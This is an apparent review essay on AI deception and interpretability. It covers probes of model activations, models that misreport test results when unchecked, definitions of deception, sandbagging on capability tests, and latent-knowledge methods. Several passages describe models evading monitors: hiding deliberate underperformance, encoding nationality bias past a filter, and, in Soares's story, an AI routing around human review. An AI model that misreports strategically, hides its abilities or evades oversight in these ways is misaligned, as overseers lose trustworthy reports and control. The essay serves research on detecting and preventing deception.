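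Training may also rule out many of the internal representations that behaviour allows. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study multi-layer linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a few examples at a time. Most of the best solutions have mismatched hidden layers, but Ziyin and Chuang prove that this method finds only solutions in which any layer of one network matches any layer of another up to rotation. This holds even when the networks differ in width and depth and are trained on different data. Two models from similar training runs may therefore be far more alike internally than their answers alone would require. The proof doesn't cover non-linear networks, in which the order of training can have a lasting effect on the hidden layers.

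### Which features researchers find

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small non-linear networks to answer two questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a 1, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other digits was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new strings, and the final layer used the two answers in the same way.

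The hidden layer just before the output still represented the easy and hard answers unequally. Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the layer's activations, while the hard answer explained only about 5%. Variance grows with the square of distance, so changing the easy answer moved the hidden vector roughly three times as far as changing the hard one.

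The hard feature was faint but no less important. Pushing the activations along its direction could flip the network's hard answer for every test string without changing any easy answer, and a smaller push was enough.

Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance, which partly explains the gap. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed it. Hard features can also take more forms. To compute whether exactly one of A and B is true, a network can check "A or B" and rule out "A and B", or it can look separately for "A without B" and "B without A". These methods produce different hidden patterns, so a researcher who looks for only one pattern finds only part of what the network uses. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs. Two networks with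 similar behaviour can differ inside just because they learned the same skills in a different order.

Many analysis methods are most sensitive to whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, for instance, keeps only the few directions along which activations vary the most. When the researchers kept two directions, they could still read the easy answer perfectly, but they could read the hard one no better than chance until they kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and leaving out a faint feature adds little error. Comparisons between networks were also misleading. Some networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

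Steering experiments can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers first have to find it, usually with the same biased methods. Lampinen and colleagues add that strongly steering one feature can overwhelm others that normally contribute, making it look like the only cause. Researchers also can't correct the bias simply by always giving more weight to the feature that is harder to learn. In one experiment, image networks of a common design represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

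For a coding agent, whether a log contains the word "error" might be an easy feature, and whether the failed test covers the function the user asked about might be a hard one. Researchers could find the easy feature, confirm by steering that it affects the agent's reports, and miss the hard one, even if the hard feature determines what the agent writes in the cases that matter most.

### Two meanings of "similar"

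Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The claim of sufficiency seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who find that similar representations can serve different functions. In the worked example, swapping the two rows of W₂ without changing the first layer keeps the hidden layer exactly the same, but the input (1, 0) now produces the output (0, 1).

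The two papers are compatible because they define both kinds of similarity differently. For Almudévar and Ortega, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are similar if neither contains any information about X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

They are functionally similar for a task if the same holds with the correct answer Y in place of X. This definition concerns what a perfect readout could extract from each representation, regardless of what the network's own readout does. The network with swapped rows is functionally similar to the original because a perfect readout could get the right answer from either hidden layer. Q also makes no difference under this definition, because Q⁻¹ recovers the old hidden vector from the new one. Braun and colleagues compare actual outputs and the geometry of hidden vectors, so for them the swap changes the function and Q changes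 the representation.

Under the information-based definitions, the proof is that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about anything that can be worked out from it. The converse fails because a task usually needs only some of that information. For example, two networks may distinguish cats from dogs equally well even though one retains the background colour and the other discards it.

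Real readouts are limited, so Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity relative to a chosen family of predictors, counting only the information those predictors can use. The two hidden layers in the worked example count as different if the family contains only rotations and reflections, but as the same if it contains all linear maps.

To test the theory, the researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models. They trained a small connecting layer to feed one network's activations into the remaining layers of another and measured how much of the accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1. But many pairs with low similarity also kept more than 95%. The researchers didn't test transformers.

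The definition of functional similarity matters for honesty. Suppose two agents have identical hidden layers that record a test failure, but one agent's readout writes "failed" and the other's writes "passed". They are functionally similar in the information-based sense, because a perfect readout could recover the failure from either agent's hidden layers, but only the first agent tells the user about it.

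### What this means for safety tests

Findings about one model's internals may not hold for another model with the same test scores, or for the same model after more training. A probe that worked on the original model may fail on the new one, as it did in the example with Q, so an evaluator has to fit and check it again.

A probe can fail even within a single model when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers. They made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. They then replayed a conversation about whether an AI model is conscious. For questions on that topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the direction reversed, so factual answers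 scored as non-factual. For basic science questions, it remained roughly stable. The model's answers can also shift during such a conversation, so the result doesn't show different internals behind identical behaviour. But it does mean that a probe's label may hold only in contexts like those where researchers tested it.

The more serious risk is that two models agree on every test input but differ on others. General linear solutions already allow this, because training does not constrain input directions that never occur in the data. Suppose every log of a failure in a test set contains the word "FAILED" in capitals. An agent that tracks failures and one that tracks the capitals would give the same reports on the whole set, but would disagree on the first log that describes a failure in lower case. Friedl and colleagues prove a related limit on what training on answers can guarantee.

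A change like Q carries no such risk, because the two networks give the same output for every input. Honest networks can be changed in this way just as dishonest ones can, so a non-unique or odd-looking representation is not in itself a sign of deception. Even if an agent's activations for passed and failed tests have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the agent may still distinguish the two perfectly and report each result correctly, as the changed network in the example does.

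## Why would a representation between state and report make strategic misreporting possible?

Having internal representations may be what makes deception possible, though an odd-looking representation is no sign of deception. A fuel gauge can stick at "full", but it can't show a full tank only to drivers who will never check. A coding agent could report failed tests as passing only to users who won't check them. One explanation is that the agent first represents the test result and then computes what to write, so other information, such as whether the user will check, can affect the report.

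No single author gives the whole argument for this explanation. The four premises below are a reconstruction from several sources.

1. If the measured state alone determines a device's output, the device can fail but can't choose what to say.
2. A network that first represents the state and then computes a report can learn any mapping from one to the other.
3. If the network also represents its audience and the consequences of its reports, the mapping can depend on them.
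4. If some false reports earn a reward, training or planning can find them.

If all four are true, a capable network can come to misreport when misreporting pays.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a mathematical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, gives the second premise a simple form. An agent turns a situation *s* into an internal state P(*s*), then turns that state into a reply:

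reply = E(P(*s*))

Here E can be any mapping from internal states to replies. Suppose an agent can distinguish only failed tasks from completed ones, and can write only "failed" or "done". It has four possible mappings: honest reports, reversed reports, always "done" and always "failed". If it can also distinguish tasks that someone will check from tasks that no one will, it has four situations and 2⁴ = 16 mappings. One of these is still honest reporting, and another is to write "failed" only when the task failed and someone will check, and "done" otherwise. An agent that can't tell which tasks people will check can't follow this second mapping, because it must reply identically to situations it can't tell apart.

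Mahran proves that a suitable E exists for any mapping, but not that a particular network could compute it or would learn it.

The third premise is what many researchers fear most. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) describes a model that behaves as its designers intend when it perceives close oversight and pursues other goals when it doesn't. Such a model needs information about its overseers, and some evidence suggests that this information helps. In an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel that Mahran discusses, models followed instructions to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know it was there, and 16–36% when they knew and tried to hide what they were doing. Most attempts to hide still failed, and trying to hide also made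 most models less successful at underperforming.

### An example with inspections

Suppose a false "done" earns an agent 1 if no one checks it and costs 4 if someone does, while an honest "failed" earns 0. Users check 30% of reports. If the agent can't predict the checks, lying about every failed task earns on average

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5

so honesty is better. But an agent that can tell which reports users will check can lie only about the rest, which earns it 0.7 per failed task.

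The agent's predictions don't have to be perfect. If it guesses correctly with probability *a*, whether or not a check is coming, and lies only when it expects none, it earns 0.7*a* − 1.2(1 − *a*), or 1.9*a* − 1.2, per failed task. This is positive once *a* exceeds about 0.63, and is 0.32 at 80% accuracy.

Suppose also that half of all tasks fail, a correct "done" earns 1, and "failed" always earns 0. We can then separate the value of knowing about the failure from the value of knowing about the check.

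| What the agent can tell | Its best policy | Average earnings per task |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | always "done" | 0.25 |
| whether the task failed | honest reports | 0.50 |
| whether someone will check | "done" if no one will check, otherwise "failed" | 0.70 |
| both | "failed" only if the task failed and someone will check | 0.85 |

The agent that sees only the checks also gives many false reports. But it doesn't represent the failures, so its reports don't contradict anything it represents. It is more like someone who signs off work without looking at it. The last agent represents which tasks failed and still writes "done" when it is safe, which is strategic misreporting. It earns the most, and it needs to represent both the failures and the checks to get its full advantage.

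Training could produce this policy without any planning by the agent. If the agent sometimes writes a false "done" by chance, the reward strengthens that response in situations like the unchecked ones, and the penalty weakens it in situations like the checked ones. This requires only a cue that predicts the checks, such as the day of the week. A model that can plan might instead work out the policy from a description of how its users check reports, even if it had never been rewarded for lying.

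The example also suggests a defence. If users pick the reports to check at random after the reports arrive, the agent has no cue to represent. Lying then earns 1 − 5*q* on average, where *q* is the share of reports they check, so honesty is better if they check more than 20%.

### When a signal is false

Calling an agent's "done" false assumes that the word has a meaning that doesn't depend on how the agent uses it. Philosophers and biologists use sender–receiver games to study this problem. In the basic version, described in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012), a sender sees the world but can only send signs to a receiver, who can act but sees only the signs. If both benefit from the same actions, they can settle on a convention that gives arbitrary signs meaning.

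In these games, the information in a signal is the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this to define deception without mentioning intentions. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) summarises his definition, under which a sender deceives if it systematically conveys misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* shows a problem with this, using a simplified version of a standard firefly example. A firefly enters a new area that contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. Then a predator evolves the same flash. A firefly that sees the predator's flash lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, approaches, and gets eaten,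 so the flash is misinformation that benefits the sender.

But suppose the prey species adapts, and its members respond to a flash as if the probability of a mate were 2/3 and the probability of a predator 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability of a predator now rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is the right direction. By this measure the signal no longer misleads the prey, even though the predator still catches them with a false mating signal.

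*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2017) accepted this conclusion and held that the predator's flash isn't really deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead the receiver. *Propositional Content in Signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) takes a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. On this account, the flash means "mate" because mates both benefit from finding each other, so it is false when a predator sends it. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states have different signals.

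The same reasoning applies to the agent that can tell both whether a task failed and whether someone will check. It writes "done" for all completed tasks, which are 50% of the total, and for the unchecked failures, which are 35%. For a manager who knows this policy but doesn't know which reports someone will check, "done" means that the task is complete with probability 50/85, or 59%. When the task has in fact failed, the report still makes the manager's belief less accurate, because it lowers the probability of failure from 50% to 41%. Knowing the policy therefore reduces the effect of the lies but doesn't eliminate it. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, "done" also keeps its ordinary meaning, because the agent and the manager both benefit when the agent reports a completed task as complete.

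Looking only at the probability of the true state can also miss deception. In an example from a comment on the firefly essay, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder. If the object is in the north, a hostile witness says "south". The searcher then gives south a probability of 2/3 and goes the wrong way, although the probability of north has also risen, from 1/4 to 1/3. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds that theories like Skyrms's also err in the other direction, counting some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

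### A causal definition of deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, put intention back into the definition of deception, but describe intention in terms of behaviour. They start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. They express each part of this definition in a structural causal game, a diagram of how the players' decisions, the facts and the payoffs depend on one another.

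Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

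In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending. If it retreated, it would earn 1 for the suitable action but be attacked. The target can't do better either, because nine out of ten signallers that defend are strong.

According to Ward and colleagues, the signaller deceives the target about being strong if three conditions hold:

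- The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) works through the test for this: if the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3. It defends only to prevent the attack, so it intends that outcome.
- The target believes that the signaller is strong, and this is false. The target counts as believing it because it acts as it would if it knew the signaller were strong, and would have attacked had it known otherwise.
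- The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong. This holds because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't respond to the fact.

When the signaller is weak, it meets all three. The definition also excludes two kinds of innocent error. A submarine that sends the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel may unintentionally give another submarine a false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in misleads the player, but believes the call.

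The definition doesn't require anyone to look inside the signaller, so it can be used for AI systems whose internal states are in dispute. But Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. They also treat belief as all or nothing. Apollo Research drops the condition about the deceiver's own belief, partly because a person may say something they think is only probably false. Its definition also includes failed attempts and treats being strategic as a matter of degree.

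### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

An agent can regularly mislead people, and benefit from it, without representing them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes such cases using a scale adapted from Mitchell and Thompson's research on animals.

In passive deception, something misleads others just by being what it is. A stick insect's body fools predators, and the insect can't prevent this. Conditioned deception is a response to a situation, either innate, as when a threatened opossum plays dead, or learned. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, just because whining has opened the door before, and then play in the garden. An AI example is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. In tactical deception, an agent acts because of the effect it expects the act to have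 on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent overestimate the player's hand, and would play differently against an opponent who never folds.

To tell conditioned from tactical deception, researchers can change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Similarly, an experimenter could tell a coding agent that the user has already read the test log. A false "passed" can no longer deceive that user, so if the agent keeps writing it, it is probably not reasoning about the user's beliefs. If the agent stops, it may be reasoning about them, or it may just have learned to respond to mentions of logs.

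Real cases can be hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. This supports the fourth premise, because the model learned a way to mislead that training rewarded. But it is unclear whether the model planned to conceal the information or acquired a reflex to write critically about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want further tests.

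Whether a model misreports by reflex or as a tactic affects which remedies will work. Developers can measure a reflex and train it away, but a model that deceives tactically may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Models can also misreport their own abilities, and they can have an incentive to overstate or understate them. An agent might exaggerate its abilities to obtain a task. In one of Apollo Research's examples, a model might do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities so that its designers consider it safe to release.

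Mahran proved in October 2026 that tests can refute an exaggerated claim but not an understated one. The theorem concerns an agent's partition, which groups its inputs into sets whose members it can't tell apart. The inputs could be, for example, two test logs, one of which contains a failure buried in the middle.

Suppose the agent can't distinguish the logs but claims that it can. An evaluator who can distinguish them sends both and asks for a verdict on each. Unless the agent answers at random, it gives the same verdict on both and gets one wrong. If it does answer at random, its chance of getting both right is at most 1/4, and its chance of doing so five times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024.

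Now suppose that the agent can distinguish the logs but claims that it can't. It can give both logs the same verdict every time, as an agent that really couldn't distinguish them would, so no test of behaviour can separate the two agents. An agent that couldn't distinguish the logs couldn't fake the ability, because it can't respond to a difference that it doesn't perceive.

The theorem is also a reason not to treat failure as evidence of concealment. In another of Mahran's examples, a judge looks only at the final answers of worked solutions. One model also reads the reasoning, but hides this and passes all the judge's tests. An honest model that misreads 8 as 3 fails some of them. A detector that treated every failure as concealment would flag the honest model and miss the one that hides what it reads.

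The theorem covers only perfect imitation. To imitate a weaker model, an agent must know how that model behaves, and it may get this wrong. Telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well, so a model that passes the test may still lack the ability. The result also applies only to an unchanged model, because fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights produces a different agent, which may no longer hide what it can do.

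Evidence that the agent doesn't control also helps. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can use it to hide only what all the others miss, provided that the others are undisturbed and the evaluator checks the sources against each other. An evaluator can therefore catch a false "passed" by comparing it with a test log that the agent can't edit. Asking the agent to explain itself in the same message adds no such evidence, because the agent writes the explanation too.

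### Is an internal representation necessary or sufficient?

An intermediate step between state and report doesn't by itself make misreporting possible. A fuel gauge has one too, such as an electric current that varies with the fuel level and moves the needle. The gauge's wiring fixes how the current moves the needle, and normally nothing else affects the reading. In a network, training shapes the mapping from representation to report, and that mapping can take in other information, such as who is asking.

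Tactical deception seems to require some representation of the facts and the audience. An agent that lies only when no one will check must respond to some sign of whether anyone will check, and bluffing an opponent requires some model of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues offer as a counterexample a table that stores a reply to every possible question. An observer might classify some of its replies as strategic deception, though the table only looks them up. But such a table is physically impossible, since storing all of an older language model's possible replies would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. And if its makers had copied the replies from a language model, that model would already have represented the facts and the audience when it produced them. The example shows that deceptive behaviour doesn't logically require a representation,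 but it gives little reason to expect deception without one in a real network.

Representation isn't sufficient for misreporting, though. The agent that can distinguish both failures and checks has sixteen possible mappings, one of which is honest reporting. Mahran states that the proofs establish what a model could do, not whether it will do it. Honest communication also uses knowledge of the audience's beliefs. A good teacher needs to know what a student wrongly believes in order to correct it, and could use the same knowledge to mislead the student.

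A system can also mislead people when nothing inside it conflicts with what it tells them, as with camouflage or sincere mistakes about oneself. Suppose an agent promises to rerun all the tests before it merges a change, and its activations at that moment encode a prediction that it will. An hour later, with the deadline close, it merges the change without running them. The agent has misrepresented its own future conduct, but a tool that compared its promise with its prediction would find no mismatch. Training could encourage such optimistic predictions if users rate confident promises highly and no one checks whether the agent keeps them.

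Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent isn't deceiving anyone, because it believes what it promises, as the umpire believes the call. Under Skyrms's conditions, however, it may be deceiving users, since its promises systematically misinform them and earn it approval to their detriment.

### Deception spread over innocent steps

Even when a model represents its audience and uses that representation to mislead, there may be no single deceptive thought to find. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that deception can result from a combination of steps that each look harmless and are useful elsewhere.

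Soares tells a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has acquired an internal filter that shuts down thoughts leading toward deception. The AI finds that long instructions cause long delays. The delays come from people reviewing the instructions, but the filter blocks any thought about how to avoid review. The AI still notices a statistical pattern, and calculates that a very long message has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. Training has taught it to avoid accidents of that size.

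The AI's attempts to find out what causes the delays keep stalling because the filter stops them. A separate process that restarts stalled work tries a general technique that has helped before, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It draws a graph with a node for each member of the laboratory staff and numbers for how carefully each tends to check. A search through the graph finds that the AI should wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. The AI has found a way around human review without a thought that the filter flags as deceptive.

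The developers can't easily extend the filter to such graphs, because the AI uses the same methods for strategy games and for routing traffic through networks. Soares claims more generally that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals, that this is a fact about the world, and that an AI good at finding and using facts will tend to find this one too.

The story is compatible with the third premise because the graph still represents the staff and how carefully they check, but in a form the filter never learned to recognise. A probe trained on ordinary thoughts about people could miss this representation for the same reason.

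Smith and colleagues use a chess program to illustrate a related possibility. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect them, yet the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack", because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. If deception arose this way, there might be no shared internal pattern for a detector to learn. They doubt that language models work exactly like this, but think that models that reason at length without writing words might come closer.

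Soares sees two ways to prevent this. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, so that it could consider deceiving them and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. In the inspection example, this would mean changing the payoffs so that sending a false "done" is never advantageous. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage of deception, which Soares thinks would require a far deeper understanding of how the AI works than penalising visible deception in training does.

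Commenting on Soares's draft, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, said he thought most people who hope to make AI non-deceptive want to train it to report its internal states faithfully, not just punish deceptive behaviour. Xu also saw the story as a case of an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that some researchers at major laboratories did seem to be proposing punishment alone. Soares also thought training for faithful reports would run into a similar problem, because an AI might understand its internal states perfectly well and not care about reporting them.

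Xu then asked why an AI that couldn't think about deception directly would use something as elaborate as an abstract graph, when more mundane ways around the filter should be easier to find. Soares called this a fine question and left it open. If mundane routes are more likely, developers may find them easier to anticipate, but they would still have to block each one without damaging abilities the AI needs for honest work.

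## Do models hold information that their answers leave out?

A model can answer wrongly while its activations carry the right answer, even if it has nothing to gain from the error. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". A model may well continue with "smallest", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but the sentence is then hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 wrote that Pluto was the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. A model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier words, so it may be partway through a sentence before anything in its activations marks the sentence as false.

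Azaria and Mitchell mention two other ways this can happen. The probability of a correct answer may be split among many wordings. If four correct wordings each have a probability of 0.15 and one wrong answer has 0.2, the wrong answer is the most likely single output, though the correct ones add up to 0.6. Models also usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so they sometimes pick an unlikely, wrong one.

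These cases don't fit the usual categories well. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish deception, which benefits the system, from hallucination, which they attribute to a lack of ability. A model that holds the right answer and gains nothing by giving the wrong one fits neither definition.

### Finding truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read correct answers from a model's activations without telling their probe which answers were correct. Such a method would be useful when people can't check the answers themselves, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right.

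For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write out one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", run the model on both, and save the activations. The two versions always end in different words, and a probe could easily pick up on that. To prevent this, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each result into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. They adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

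[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term favours confident answers by being small only if one of the probabilities is near 0. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both versions produces a loss of 0.25, and giving 0 to both produces a loss of 1. The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, here 0.85, so it answers "yes".

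Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations and kept the more accurate one.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads answers from a model's internal activations, on six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 62.8% for the models' own answers. But the models tended to favour one of the two possible answers, and adjusting the threshold between them raised the models' accuracy to 67.2% without using their activations. This correction removed just over half of CCS's apparent advantage.

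A further experiment gives better evidence of a gap. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most of the models weren't misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model still held the information when its answers got worse.

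### Learning from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell did use labels. They reasoned that a model needs to register whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is more likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of a language model, using five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with activations from OPT-6.7b and 83% with those from Llama 2 7B. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements itself, its accuracy was about 54%, barely better than guessing. The same kind of classifier, trained on activations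 from BERT, an older language model, did no better than that, so the classifier wasn't relying on something that any network would extract from the sentences.

Of the five OPT layers tested, the 20th of 32 gave the highest accuracy. The last layer gave only 64%, perhaps because it is mainly used to choose the next token.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations gets 75%. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on a paper written with Kevin Liu, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Andreas, Casper (2023) argues that this gap usually doesn't mean the model knows the answer to about 5% of the questions and says something else.

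The researchers compared the two methods question by question. For each question they plotted the probability that the model's answer gave to the truth against the probability that the probe gave to it. Where the two differed, they distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- In deception, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Casper puts the word in quotation marks, since the pattern doesn't establish any intention.
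- In confabulation, either the model or the probe is unsure, so its answer is close to a guess.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions, as two imperfect methods might.

If models often concealed what they knew, and probes could detect it, many points would fall in the corner of the plots for deception. The researchers found no notable cluster there in the few models and datasets they tested. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for much more of the disagreement between probes and answers. The plots were also roughly symmetrical about the diagonal, so the model did better than the probe on some questions.

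Most of the probes' advantage seemed to come from calibration. A well-calibrated method is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.7. The probe had trained on many labelled examples of the task, which calibrated its confidence, while the model had to answer without any. After the researchers trained the model on true examples from the same dataset, it answered the questions better than the probe did. They got the same result with probes trained for consistency, as in CCS, instead of on labels. Combining the model's answers with the probe's worked better than using either alone, as expected if each makes some mistakes that the other doesn't.

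In a 2023 thesis, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, Liu found that a probe on the last hidden layer improved accuracy by lowering the model's confidence in wrong answers. Confident errors that contradict the model's activations therefore seem to be rare in ordinary question answering. Researchers who want to study such errors have mostly had to train models to make them.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

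In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. The researchers made 96 such models by training eight base models on each of 12 datasets.

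They then trained probes using only Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. In Bob's prompts, the two answers differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovers:

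share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling comes from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe that received the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. Its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it still recovered about three quarters of the gap.

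CCS recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when its training data included Bob's prompts. CCS needs no labels, so it was meant to be usable on untrustworthy data like Bob's prompts.

These models give wrong answers while the correct ones can still be read from their internal representations, and better calibration can't explain that. However, fine-tuning also trained each model to give the correct answers under the name Alice. The experiment shows that training a model to answer wrongly needn't erase the right answer, but it doesn't measure how often a model without this fine-tuning represents a right answer and fails to give it.

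### Correct answers that never come up

For that we need a measure that treats the inside of the model and its outputs alike. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a way of scoring answers, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to a question and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

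An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

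| Way of scoring the answers | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| linear probe on the activations | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using Gemma and two models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe beat every external score for each model and each type of question. On average its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, as in ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because Llama was relatively good at judging answers when asked, even those it was unlikely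 to write.

For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. This limits the practical use of the hidden knowledge. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

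Casper's warning about calibration applies less here. K compares answers to the same question, so making a model uniformly more or less confident wouldn't change K. But the probe had learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, while the external scores involved no such training. Part of the gap could come from what the probe learned about the task.

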